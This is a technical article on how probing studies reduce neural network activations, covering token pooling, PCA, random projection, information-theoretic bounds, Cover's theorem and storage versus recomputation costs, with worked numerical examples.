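# Dimensionality reduction and subsampling in probing studies of neural network activations

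## Activations, probes and the points at which data are reduced

Probing is a method for finding out what information a neural network carries in its internal states. A researcher runs labelled inputs through a trained network, records its activations (the numbers it computes on the way to its output), and trains a small separate classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from them. If the probe does well on inputs outside its training set, the activations carry some information about the labelled property. Researchers have probed language models for geography, the truth of statements and the position on an Othello board. Companies now also use probes as monitors that need little compute. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes at Google DeepMind that flag requests for help with cyberattacks.

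A network produces far more activation values than most researchers can store, so nearly every probing study averages, selects or compresses them before training a probe. Each step removes information, and the probe's score applies only to what remains.

### The activation array

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model holds one vector, a list of numbers, for every token. This vector is the token's activation, or hidden state, at that layer, and its number of coordinates is the model's width, written d. In a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models, researchers usually record the activation from the residual stream, a running total to which every layer adds. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, define this activation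 as the sum of the token's input embedding (its starting vector) and the outputs of all attention and feed-forward blocks up to and including that layer. Attention blocks move information between tokens. In most language models, a token's vector can depend on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so only the final token's vector can reflect the whole text.

Collect these vectors for a whole dataset and the result is an array with four axes: texts × tokens × layers × width. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and a width of 4,096. One text of 400 tokens therefore gives

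400 × 32 × 4,096 = 52,428,800 numbers,

or about 52 million. The final token's vector at a single layer has 4,096 numbers, which is 12,800 times fewer. The whole saving comes from dropping 399 of the 400 tokens and 31 of the 32 layers (400 × 32 = 12,800); the one vector that survives is intact. For 10,000 such texts the full array has about 524 billion entries and the reduced one about 41 million.

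### Training and scoring a probe

Truth makes a good running example, because so many studies have looked for it. Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, probed four models with simple statements such as "The city of Paris is in France", each with a label of true or false. They recorded the final token's vector h at a given layer, subtracted the mean μ of the training vectors, and fitted a vector of weights w in the formula

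p(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The dot product multiplies each coordinate by its weight and adds the results, and σ turns the sum into a probability. Training adjusts w to lower the cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. The network's weights stay frozen. The probe is linear because its score is a weighted sum. The vector w is a direction in the space of activations, and the further a statement's vector lies along it, the higher the probability of "true".

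A probe with 4,096 weights, trained on perhaps a few thousand statements, can easily fit chance patterns in its training data. Researchers therefore score it on held-out examples, and they must choose carefully how to split the data. Sadeghi and Becker used TruthfulQA, in which each question has several true and false answers, and split it by question. A random split over answers would have put the same questions in both the training and held-out sets.

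The usual score is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026) explains it as how often you would win a bet that a randomly drawn positive example scores higher than a randomly drawn negative one. Suppose two true statements score 2.1 and 0.7, and two false ones score 0.9 and −1.0. The true statement scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Chance level is 0.5. A value near 0 means that the probe separates the two classes but ranks them backwards. When Poulis and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements, the AUROC on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") was close to 0 in layers 4 to 10.

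The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it needs no threshold, but it can make a probe look better than it is at the threshold someone has to pick. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations that could lead to serious harm. Their preferred design had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on development data. Yet at a threshold that flagged 1% of the low-stakes conversations, their best probe caught only 43% of the high-stakes ones.

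### The first linear probes, and layers too large for them

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced linear probing for image classifiers. They trained a separate linear classifier on each of many layers to predict the same classes as the network, and kept the probes' training from changing the network. In ResNet-50, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probes' error fell from 0.94 at the earliest block they probed to 0.31 at the last. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) credits Azaria and Mitchell (2023) with extending probing to truth in language models, and adds that Levinstein and Herrmann then found that such probes failed on negations.

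The first few layers of the image classifier Inception v3 have a few million features each (height × width × channels, where a channel is the output of one learned filter across the image). The weights of a single probe on such a layer take up a few gigabytes, more than the entire network. Alain and Bengio therefore kept a random subset of the features, the same subset for every image. For ResNet-50, they pooled each channel over height and width, which leaves one number per channel. They also considered learning a projection to fewer dimensions, but thought this was probably a worse idea than it sounds because the projection matrix can need more storage than the probe. They reduced the features partly to save space and partly because a probe with too many inputs can fit even random labels, which would make its score meaningless.

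Neither reduction treated all layers equally. In Inception v3, each probe received 1,000 features, which was a quarter of the total at a point with 4,000 but about 0.2% at a point with 426,320. Alain and Bengio conceded that they had no simple fair solution, but pointed out that 13 of the 17 probes started from more than 100,000 features, so most comparisons were between similar cases. Pooling in ResNet-50 also left the probes with unequal inputs. The early blocks have 256 channels and the last ones 2,048, so the late probes received eight times as many features. This cannot fully explain their better scores, because the error also fell from 0.77 to 0.51 across the six blocks with 1,024 channels, but the reduction could still account for part of the apparent effect of depth.

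Even after such cuts, probing still required a lot of computation for the time. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2020) say in *Feature Space Saturation during Training* that these probes can need significantly more computing time and memory than training the model they examine.

### Five places to cut

Researchers can reduce activation data along each axis of the array or by changing the number format. They can run fewer texts, keep fewer tokens from each text, or merge many tokens into one vector. They can also keep fewer layers. McKenzie and colleagues used layer 31 of the 80 in Llama-3.3-70B, while *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations* (2026) describes a probe for every layer except the earliest, with a second classifier to combine their scores. Researchers can keep fewer coordinates, either at random, as in Inception v3, or by a more deliberate method such as principal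 component analysis or a sparse autoencoder. They can also store each number in 16 or 8 bits instead of 32, which lowers precision without changing the array's shape.

Most studies reduce the data in several of these ways at once. To train their sentiment probe, Sadeghi and Becker drew 2,000 Yelp reviews, took the first 120 words of each, and kept only the final token's activations from one layer slightly below the middle of the model. They did not reduce the width. In a review longer than 120 words, the "last token" is therefore the end of word 120, which may be in the middle of a sentence.

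### Last-token, mean and max pooling

Token pooling turns the vectors of many tokens into one vector or one score. Here, h₁, …, hₙ are the vectors of a text's n tokens at one layer, and z is the single vector that replaces them.

- Last-token pooling: z = hₙ
- Mean pooling: z = (h₁ + h₂ + … + hₙ) / n
- Max pooling: zⱼ = the largest of h₁ⱼ, …, hₙⱼ, separately for each coordinate j

Other pooling rules learn each token's weight from the training data. Researchers can also skip pooling during training and treat every token as a separate example, as the research group EleutherAI notes in a post on probe design.

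Papers disagree about the order of operations. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, first merge the vectors and then apply the linear score. McKenzie and colleagues write their formulas the other way round, with a score for every token and then a mean or maximum of the scores. For mean pooling with a linear probe the order makes no difference:

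w · [(h₁ + … + hₙ) / n] + b = [(w · h₁ + b) + … + (w · hₙ + b)] / n

The weighted sum of averaged activations equals the average of the individual tokens' weighted sums, and averaging leaves the constant b unchanged. A researcher who plans to train a linear probe on mean-pooled activations can therefore store one averaged vector per text and layer without losing any information the probe would use. In the 400-token example, this reduces storage by a factor of 400.

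With a linear probe, scoring the average activation gives the same result as averaging the tokens' scores, provided the scores are taken before σ. Averaging the tokens' probabilities gives a different number because σ is non-linear, and so does averaging the outputs of any probe with a non-linear step inside it. Suppose two tokens have one-dimensional activations, 2 and −2, and the probe replaces negative numbers with zero. Averaging first gives 0, so the probe outputs 0. Applying the probe first gives 2 and 0, which average to 1. The text of Kramár and colleagues describes a small neural network applied to the pooled or single-token vector, but their formula averages the network's outputs over tokens, which is a different probe.

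With max pooling, the order of pooling and applying the probe matters even when the probe is linear. Suppose two tokens have activations (3, 0) and (0, 2), and the probe's weights are (1, −1). The coordinate-wise maximum of the activations is (3, 2), which matches neither token's activation, and its score is 1. The tokens' scores are 3 and −2, so the maximum of the scores is 3. Two studies that both report "max pooling" can therefore have measured different things, and only a study that pools activations before applying the probe can work from one stored vector per text.

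### What a probe result can support

If a probe separates true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.95, that result might be evidence for several conclusions, some much stronger than others.

The most modest claim is a *decodability claim*, that a classifier can predict truth from the vectors it received. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a classifier by Bürger and colleagues reached 94% accuracy on clear truths and lies from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B, after some preprocessing and projection. A held-out score is enough to test this claim for statements like those in the test set, but it does not show that the network worked out what is true. When Alain and Bengio put probes on an untrained network for recognising handwritten digits, its random layers alone reduced the error from 8% to 2%. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) proposes comparing every probe score with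 a floor, meaning the score that simple inputs can achieve without the network. He applied a floor computed from the text alone to four well-known probing studies, including one on truth. Some of their claims held up, but the text largely explained others.

An *absence claim* holds instead that the network's activations do not carry the property. A failed probe is weak evidence for such a claim, and it gets weaker as the study discards more of the array. Poulis and colleagues found that the truth of simple city statements becomes readable in early to middle layers, but that of arithmetic statements such as "37 + 15 = 52" only much later. A researcher who had kept a single early layer would have missed the truth of the arithmetic statements. A linear probe can also fail when the information is present. Alain and Bengio point out that processing cannot add information about the input, so a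 later layer has at most as much as an earlier one. Their probes nevertheless did better on later layers, which means that the early layers held the information in a form that a linear classifier could not exploit.

A *location claim* is a claim about which token, layer or coordinates represent truth, and it requires data from more than one place. *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) reports that probing accuracy peaks in the middle layers, a finding that requires activations from several layers. Mean pooling likewise rules out claims about token position, because the average does not preserve what each token contributed.

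A *format claim* is about how the network encodes the property. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, start from the finding that linear subspaces separate true from false statements, and they reproduce such a subspace in a one-layer toy model. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, linear probes scored higher than small neural networks. This is consistent with a linear format, but a flexible probe can also score lower because it overfits. Format can also depend on the layer. Bürger and colleagues described truth as occupying two dimensions, one of which flips sign when a sentence contains "not". Poulis and colleagues measured both dimensions at every layer and found that the sign-flipping one dominates early and fades by the middle layers. The two are about equally strong at layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had chosen to analyse.

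The strongest conclusion is a *use claim*, that the network's own computation depends on the encoded truth value. A held-out score cannot establish this, because a probe reads activations without changing them. Testing it requires an intervention such as steering, which adds a direction to the activations while the model runs to see how the output changes. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions for truthfulness and for sentiment and tried each one both as a probe and for steering. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the directions that worked best for steering were closer to the difference between the two class means than the best probe was. A direction that detects truth well may therefore differ considerably from the one that changes the model's answers.

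## What mathematics shows about pooling and projection

Some limits on what a probe can show after a reduction follow from mathematics alone, for any network and any property. They depend on assumptions that real activations may not meet.

### The data-processing inequality

Information theory measures uncertainty in bits. If half the statements in a dataset are true and half are false, the label Y has an entropy H(Y) of 1 bit. The mutual information I(Y; R) is the average drop in that uncertainty for a reader who sees the activations R and makes the best possible use of them. Let c be any reduction computed from the activations, such as an average over tokens or a projection to 100 coordinates. The data-processing inequality is then

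I(Y; c(R)) ≤ I(Y; R).

The reason is that anyone who holds R can compute c(R) and go on from there, so R is worth at least as much.

A probe's score puts a floor under these quantities. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, show that the entropy of the label minus the probe's expected cross-entropy can never exceed the mutual information. Put together, the two results give

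H(Y) − (cross-entropy of a probe on c(R)) ≤ I(Y; c(R)) ≤ I(Y; R).

Suppose a truth probe on final-token vectors has a cross-entropy of 0.25 bits on held-out statements. Those vectors then carry at least 0.75 bits about truth, and so does the full array of tokens and layers. If the cross-entropy is instead 1 bit, no better than guessing, the lower bound is 0, and the full array could carry anything from 0 to 1 bit. Success on reduced data therefore supports the claim that the information can be decoded from the full activations, but failure does not support the claim that it is absent from them, or even from the reduced vectors, because a better probe might have succeeded.

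This argument requires the reduction to use only the activations. A researcher who uses the test labels to pick tokens adds outside information. The inequality applies to dropping tokens, layers, coordinates or decimal places, but not to dropping texts, because a smaller sample may represent a different population. The held-out cross-entropy is also only an estimate, subject to sampling error.

*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) relies on the fact that a linear probe on a hidden state cannot have more mutual information with the correct answer than the hidden state itself has. If the probe has more than the model's own output, then the model is failing to use information in its hidden state. This conclusion doesn't require knowing exactly how much information the hidden state contains.

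### Information in principle and usable information

Pimentel and colleagues reached a more radical conclusion by proposing that probing be understood as estimating mutual information. On this view, a researcher should always use the most accurate probe available, however complex, because it gives the tightest bound. They also assumed that a network never gives two different inputs the same vector. Someone with unlimited computing power could then reconstruct the sentence from the vectors, so the inequality applies in both directions, and the vectors of BERT, an early transformer language model, contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself. On this definition, looking for syntax in the activations is pointless because the answer is known in advance.

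Later work supports the assumption for current language models. In *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) prove that different prompts almost surely lead to different final-token vectors. The distance between two prompts' vectors is a smooth function of the model's weights, and they show that it is zero either everywhere or only on a vanishingly small set of weights. They rule out the first case by constructing, for any two prompts, weights that produce different vectors. They also show that ordinary training does not move a randomly initialised model into that small set. In billions of comparisons on six models, they found no two prompts with the same vector.

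Nikolaou and colleagues' algorithm for recovering a prompt needs the vectors of every token at a layer. Working from left to right, it tries vocabulary entries at each position until one reproduces the observed vector. Recovery from the final vector alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) also describes the difficulty as computing the answer, since only one answer is correct.

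This makes mutual information nearly useless as a guide to data reduction. By that measure, keeping only the final token's vector loses nothing. Even a single number per text would preserve all the information, since a random weighted sum of that vector's coordinates almost surely differs between any two texts in a finite collection. This argument relies on exact arithmetic (Nikolaou and colleagues list quantization, which rounds numbers to a coarser grid, among the ways to create collisions). More importantly, no realistic probe could decode such a number.

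*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) responded to Pimentel and colleagues' conclusion that probing has no clear purpose. It concluded that the purpose of probing is not to estimate mutual information. An encrypted document has the same mutual information with its topic as the readable version, because the definition allows unlimited computation, including breaking the cipher, yet the readable version is more useful.

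They measured usable information instead, a quantity introduced by Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. It starts from a set 𝒱 of permitted predictors, for example all linear probes. Let H_𝒱(Y | R) be the lowest expected cross-entropy that any predictor in 𝒱 can reach when it sees R, and H_𝒱(Y) the lowest without R. The usable information is

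I_𝒱(R → Y) = H_𝒱(Y) − H_𝒱(Y | R).

If 𝒱 contains every possible predictor, this quantity is ordinary mutual information. With a smaller 𝒱, processing the data can increase the quantity, as decrypting a message does for a human reader. *Data Checklist* (2024) explains that this does not break the data-processing inequality, because processing creates no new information and only makes existing information easier to use.

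So does the inequality still hold for a linear probe? It does if the reduction is also linear and the probe has unlimited training data. Write the reduction as a matrix P. A probe with weights w on the reduced vector Pr computes

w · (Pr) = (Pᵀw) · r,

which is the score of another linear probe, with weights Pᵀw, on the full vector r. Token selection, mean pooling, layer selection, coordinate subsets, PCA and random projection are all linear in this sense (PCA also subtracts a constant, which the probe can absorb). None of them can help the best linear probe.

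Max pooling is non-linear, so it can raise a linear probe's score. For example, suppose each text has two tokens, with scores x₁ and x₂, and a text is positive if either score exceeds 1. On a plot of x₁ against x₂, the negative texts fill a quadrant and the positive texts wrap around its corner. No straight line separates the two classes, but a threshold of 1 on the larger score does. A sparse autoencoder also has a non-linear step, so it could raise a linear probe's score too.

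In practice, a linear reduction often raises held-out scores, and the reason must be limited data. Pimentel and colleagues saw a similar effect when they compared BERT's vectors with fastText vectors, which depend on the word alone and therefore cannot carry more information than BERT's about a word's part of speech. BERT did better in only five of eleven languages. In Turkish, the BERT probe left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the part of speech, while the fastText probe left 0.23. They attributed this to the difficulty of learning the required functions from a finite training set, and called for a rigorous definition of "ease of extraction".

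Two of them, Pimentel and Cotterell, later revised the theory along these lines. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) measures the information available to a learner who has seen a given number of labelled examples. By this measure, processing the input can help the learner, and extra input can hurt. With very few labels, their probes overfitted BERT's high-dimensional vectors and did worse than with no vector at all. Reducing the number of coordinates can therefore improve a probe, even though it never adds information.

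### Averaging or taking the maximum over tokens

The inequality does not show how much a reduction loses, but a simple model can be used to calculate the loss from pooling. Suppose a linear probe assigns a score to each of a text's n tokens, and each score contains independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. In a positive text, one token's score is higher by 6s, which is enough to detect that token almost every time if it is examined alone.

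The mean spreads the shift over all tokens, so the pooled signal is 6s/n. Averaging also reduces the noise, but only to s/√n. The signal-to-noise ratio of the mean is therefore

(6s/n) / (s/√n) = 6/√n,

which is 0.6 for 100 tokens and 0.006 for a million.

The maximum behaves differently because the largest of n normal noise values grows slowly with n. Its average is at most s√(2 ln n), which is about 3.0s for 100 tokens and 5.3s for a million, so a token at 6s usually still exceeds the noise.

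The mean separates the texts better than the maximum if the property instead shifts every token slightly. Suppose each token's value is 0.1s higher in a positive text. The mean also rises by 0.1s, while its noise still falls to s/√n, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 0.1√n, which is 1 at 100 tokens and 100 at a million. The maximum rises by only 0.1s too, but the largest noise value varies between texts by about 0.4s at 100 tokens and 0.26s at a million. The table gives the AUROC for each rule, with the maximum taken over token scores.

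| Shift in positive texts | Tokens | Signal-to-noise ratio of the mean | AUROC, mean | AUROC, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6s in one token | 100 | 0.6 | 0.66 | 0.999 |
| 6s in one token | 10,000 | 0.06 | 0.52 | 0.99 |
| 6s in one token | 1,000,000 | 0.006 | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| 0.1s in every token | 100 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| 0.1s in every token | 10,000 | 10 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 0.1s in every token | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1.00 | 0.62 |

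Most properties probably fall between these extremes. If k tokens each shift by 6s, the ratio for the mean is 6k/√n, so 167 tokens in a million are enough to bring it back to 1. So whether mean pooling works depends on how the number of relevant tokens grows with text length. A harmful request in one sentence of a long document is close to the single-token case. Kramár and colleagues found that probes which worked on short inputs failed on long ones, and dilution is one possible cause.

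Independent noise is a generous assumption for the mean. Tokens in one text share a topic, an author and a format, and any of these could push all their scores in the same direction. If every pair of tokens has a noise correlation of ρ, the standard deviation of the mean is

s√(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n),

which never falls below s√ρ, however long the text. With a correlation of just 0.01, the faint shift of 0.1s has a ratio of about 1 at a million tokens instead of 100, and its AUROC drops from 1.00 to 0.76. The maximum suffers much less in the single-token case, because the shared part of the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.1s, against a shift of 6s. Correlation between neighbouring tokens alone is milder. It acts roughly like a smaller number of independent tokens, which weakens averaging and slightly lowers the largest noise value.

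Heavy-tailed noise hurts the maximum instead. Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom looks like a normal curve but produces far more extreme values. Scaled to the same standard deviation s, it exceeds about 60s once in a million draws. Even among 10,000 tokens, the largest noise value is typically above 10s, so the maximum would usually miss a signal token at 6s. The formulas for the mean's signal-to-noise ratio still hold because they require only a finite variance. A researcher who has to choose between the mean and the maximum before storing the data would benefit from first checking the distribution of token scores in ordinary texts.

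### Variance and relevance in principal component analysis

Principal component analysis chooses directions without using the labels. It finds the direction in which the activations vary most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variance, and so on. A researcher keeps the first few directions and usually reports the share of total variance they retain.

A two-coordinate example shows what can go wrong. Coordinate A has a variance of 100 and has nothing to do with the label. Coordinate B has a mean of +0.5 for true statements and −0.5 for false ones, with a standard deviation of 0.25 within each class. The classes are equally common, so B's total variance is

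0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125.

A and B are uncorrelated, so they are the principal components. Keeping only the top component, A, retains 99.7% of the variance (100/100.3125).

Before PCA, a linear probe can put all its weight on B, where the class means lie four standard deviations apart, and reach an AUROC of about 0.998. After PCA, the probe can use only A, and its AUROC falls to 0.5, because the discarded 0.3% of the variance contained all the information about truth in the activations.

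Rescaling each coordinate to unit variance beforehand helps only partly here. With two rescaled coordinates, the first component always gives both weights of equal magnitude, so it mixes the signal in B with an equal amount of A, and the AUROC is about 0.88. Keeping both components would restore it to 0.998, but in a real network with thousands of coordinates, a researcher has to find out how many components to keep to include the relevant direction. Researchers can judge this from held-out scores at several numbers of components, which experiments on real activations have measured, but not from the share of variance retained.

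PCA does well when differences between the classes account for much of the variance. If B's class means were ±50 instead of ±0.5, B would be the first component and the reduction would preserve the class difference. Other methods that minimise squared reconstruction error can also miss such differences when they are small. A sparse autoencoder, for example, can reproduce activations closely and still miss a direction that contributes little to their length.

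### Random projection and the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma

Random projection avoids PCA's preference for high-variance directions, because the researcher draws the matrix without looking at the data. Its main guarantee is a lemma that William Johnson and Joram Lindenstrauss published in 1984. For N points and a permitted distortion ε between 0 and 1, a linear map to k dimensions exists that changes every squared distance between two points by a factor between 1 − ε and 1 + ε, provided that

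k ≥ 4 ln N / (ε²/2 − ε³/3).

The proof uses a random matrix whose entries are drawn from a normal distribution and scaled by 1/√k. Any one squared distance then falls outside the permitted range with probability at most 2 exp(−(k/2)(ε²/2 − ε³/3)). Summing this bound over all N(N − 1)/2 pairs gives a total below 1 at the stated k, so some matrices must keep every squared distance within the range.

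*Random projections for linear programming* (2017) notes that the required dimension depends on the number of points and, surprisingly, not on the original width d. The lemma is therefore useful for data with a million coordinates, but much less so for activations with a few thousand.

For 10,000 points and 10% distortion, k is about 7,900. Llama-3.1-8B has a width of 4,096, so projecting its activations to k dimensions would nearly double the size of each vector. At 30% distortion, k is about 1,020, a quarter of the width. These figures guarantee only that a suitable matrix exists. For a 99% chance that the first matrix drawn is suitable, the same calculation gives about 9,900 dimensions at 10% distortion and 1,280 at 30%.

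Other versions of the lemma have different constants. *Random projections* (2019) uses 16 ln(N/δ)/ε², where δ is the permitted probability of failure, and gives around 18,000 dimensions for 1,000 points at 10% distortion. Haris and Onak (2025), in *Compression Barriers in Autoregressive Transformers*, state a version for dot products, which linear probes compute. For vectors of length at most 1, projection keeps every dot product within ε of its original value if k is at least 12 ln N/(ε² − ε³). For 10,000 points and ε = 0.1, this bound is about 12,300 dimensions.

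These worst-case guarantees are much stronger than a probe needs. A probe only has to put each point on the correct side of one boundary, whereas the lemma limits the distortion of all 50 million distances between 10,000 points. If the classes lie far from the boundary, even a large distortion will not push a point across it.

Shi, Shen and colleagues (2012), in *Is margin preserved after random projection?*, made this precise. They define the margin γ as the smallest cosine between the probe's direction and any activation, with the sign reversed for negative examples. A margin of 0.5 means that every activation points within 60 degrees of the correct direction. They prove that the projected points remain separable with a margin of at least γ − 2ε/(1 − ε), with probability at least 1 − δ, if

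k > 12 / (3ε² − 2ε³) × ln(6N/δ).

A wider margin allows a larger ε, and therefore a smaller k. For 10,000 points and δ = 0.01, a margin of 0.5 requires a little over 1,800 dimensions, while a margin of 0.1 requires about 28,000.

Even these numbers are far too conservative for typical cases. If a unit-length activation has a cosine of 0.5 with the probe direction and both are projected with the same matrix, their new dot product averages 0.5, with a standard deviation of √(1.25/k), or 0.11 at k = 100. It would have to fall by about 4.5 standard deviations to change sign. Under a normal approximation, the expected number of sign changes among 10,000 such points is about 0.04, so 100 dimensions would probably be enough. A cosine of 0.1 would require about 2,000 dimensions for the same error rate. Shi and colleagues also cite an earlier result by Balcan and colleagues in which the required number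 of dimensions doesn't depend on the number of points, as long as the researcher accepts a small share of errors.

The margin has to be a cosine because long irrelevant components can ruin a random projection too. In a counterexample by Shi and colleagues, two positive points lie at (−1, 1) and (1, 1), and two negative ones at (−1, −1) and (1, −1). A random line through the origin keeps the classes apart with probability 50%. If the points move outward until their horizontal coordinates are ±10, the gap between the classes stays the same, but the probability falls to about 6%. PCA does worse once the horizontal spread exceeds the vertical one, because its first component is then the horizontal axis, on which positive and negative points coincide.

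The counterexample depends on projecting two dimensions down to one. If activations lie exactly in a subspace of r dimensions, a random projection to r or more dimensions is almost surely invertible on that subspace, so a linear probe loses nothing apart from numerical precision. The number of dimensions the data span therefore matters as much as the number of points, but of the two, only the number of points appears in the lemma's formula.

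### Cover's theorem and training accuracy

In 1965 Thomas Cover counted the ways in which a flat boundary can divide a set of points. The count depends on the number of points N and the number of dimensions d, provided that the points are in general position. This means that they have no special alignment: no three on a line, no four on a plane, and so on. For boundaries that must pass through the origin, *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (2023) gives the exact number of labellings as

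2 × [C(N−1, 0) + C(N−1, 1) + … + C(N−1, d−1)],

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. A probe with an adjustable threshold can shift its boundary away from the origin, which works like one extra dimension. The sum then runs up to C(N−1, d), the form in *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013).

In two dimensions, all 2 × (1 + 2 + 1) = 8 labellings of three points are separable. For four points, 2 × (1 + 3 + 3) = 14 of the 16 labellings are separable. If the four points are the corners of a square, the two labellings that are not separable give one label to one diagonally opposite pair and the other label to the other pair.

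If the points have no special alignment, all 2ᴺ labellings are separable as long as N is at most d + 1. The probe has d weights and a constant b, and each example adds one equation, w · hᵢ + b = +1 or −1. There are then no more equations than unknowns, so a solution exists whatever the labels are.

A study with 1,400 examples at width 4,096 has far fewer examples than dimensions. If the activations are in general position, some linear probe will classify all 1,400 correctly for any labels, including random ones. Perfect training accuracy is therefore no evidence that the activations encode the property being probed. This problem led Alain and Bengio to reduce the number of input features to their probes. Control tasks measure it experimentally by assigning random labels.

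The share of labellings that a linear boundary can separate falls abruptly as the width is reduced. For N examples in d dimensions, it equals the probability that N − 1 coin tosses give at most d heads. With 1,400 examples, the share is 100% at 1,399 dimensions or more, about 99.7% at 750, exactly half at 699 and below 0.5% at 650. *Machine learning with neural networks* (2019) describes the same threshold as a limit on the number of points. With random labels, the largest number a linear boundary can be expected to separate is twice the number of dimensions. At 100 dimensions, fewer than one in 10²⁶⁰ labellings of the 1,400 points would be separable. A perfect fit there would be strong evidence that the labels are related to the activations, provided the researcher had not used the labels to choose the 100 dimensions.

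Real activations may have more structure than the theorem assumes. If they lie in a subspace, its dimension replaces d, as *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020) notes. Without general position, there are fewer separable labellings, and their exact number is harder to determine (*Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, 2026). A guarantee that different texts have different vectors does not ensure general position, because distinct points can still lie on the same line. A researcher can check whether a probe can fit arbitrary labels on a particular set of activations by retraining it with shuffled labels.

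Testing on held-out examples avoids the problem, since a boundary that fits random training labels has no advantage on new ones. On 400 balanced test statements with random labels, accuracy would average 50% with a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points. A held-out accuracy of 80% is therefore far above what chance would produce, even if the probe has ten times as many weights as training examples. This reasoning holds only if the test set isn't used to make any choices. If a researcher tries 32 layers or 32 reductions on random labels and reports the best test score, that score would average about 55%, assuming the 32 scores are independent. The reduction, like the probe's weights, has to be fixed before the final test.

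## Storage and computing costs

Researchers often reduce or subsample activations because they assume that keeping them all would take too much storage or computation. They can check this with a few multiplications, and some studies could have kept much more than they did.

### The size of a set of activations

A saved set of activations takes up this many bytes:

tokens × layers × width × bytes per number

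Take a corpus of 40,000 passages with 400 tokens each, or 16 million tokens, and a model with 32 layers and a width of 4,096. A 16-bit number takes 2 bytes, so one layer needs

16,000,000 × 1 × 4,096 × 2 ≈ 131 billion bytes,

or 131 GB. All 32 layers need about 4.2 TB. If the researcher keeps one vector per passage, 40,000 replaces 16 million in the formula and a layer shrinks to 0.33 GB.

| Kept for the 40,000 passages | Size | What the study can no longer do |
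|---|---|---|
| Every token, 32 layers | 4.2 TB | – |
| Every token, one layer | 131 GB | Compare layers or combine them in one probe |
| Mean vector, 32 layers | 10.5 GB | Locate the property at a token, or train a probe that scores tokens before pooling (except a linear one with a mean) |
| Mean vector, one layer | 0.33 GB | Any of the above |

Pooling reduces storage here by a factor of 400, compared with 32 for keeping a single layer. A researcher who has not yet chosen a pooling rule could save the final-token, mean and coordinate-wise maximum vectors at all 32 layers in about 31 GB, less than 1% of the full array, but could not then use attention probes or probes that take the highest token score.

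The open-source probing library lmprobe can average each text's vectors while the model runs, so the full array of unpooled vectors never has to exist. Its *Large Model Inference* guide recommends this when that array would not fit in memory.

### Storing activations or recomputing them

Instead of storing activations, a researcher can run the model again whenever a probe needs them. One run over a text, a forward pass, costs about 2 operations per parameter per token, because each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, use this approximation to illustrate how much cheaper a linear probe is than a separate classifier model. For a model with 8 billion parameters, the example corpus requires

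2 × 8,000,000,000 × 16,000,000 ≈ 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations.

An accelerator (a GPU or similar processor) would finish in about 11 minutes at an assumed sustained speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second. A poorly tuned setup could be several times slower.

The approximation omits the work of comparing tokens with each other in the attention blocks. This comparison takes about 4 × width operations per layer for each earlier token, which adds less than 1% for passages of 400 tokens but comes to about 16 times the rest of the forward pass for a prompt of a million tokens.

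The probe itself requires very little computation. A linear probe on one layer takes 8,192 operations per token, about two million times fewer than the forward pass. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of a linear probe that reads 46 layers at once and needs about 377,000 operations per token, while even a small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion.

Reading stored activations back is usually the slowest step in using them. The table compares reading time with computing time for the same corpus, assuming a reading speed of 1 GB per second and the computing speed given above. The larger model has 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192.

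| Model | Layers needed | Stored size | Time to read | Time to recompute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 1 | 131 GB | 2 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 8 billion parameters | 32 | 4.2 TB | 70 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 1 | 262 GB | 4 minutes | 93 minutes |
| 70 billion parameters | 80 | 21 TB | 5.8 hours | 93 minutes |

One forward pass produces every layer, so recomputing takes the same time for 32 layers as for one (or less, if the run can stop at an early layer). Reading time grows with each layer. With 16-bit numbers, the two take equally long when the number of layers is

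(parameters × reading speed) / (width × computing speed).

This is about 5 layers (15% of the total) for the smaller model and 21 layers (27%) for the larger one. The share is higher for the larger model because it does more arithmetic for every activation value it produces. Faster disks also favour storage. At 10 GB per second, reading the activations from all 32 layers of the smaller model would take 7 minutes, which is less than recomputing them would take.

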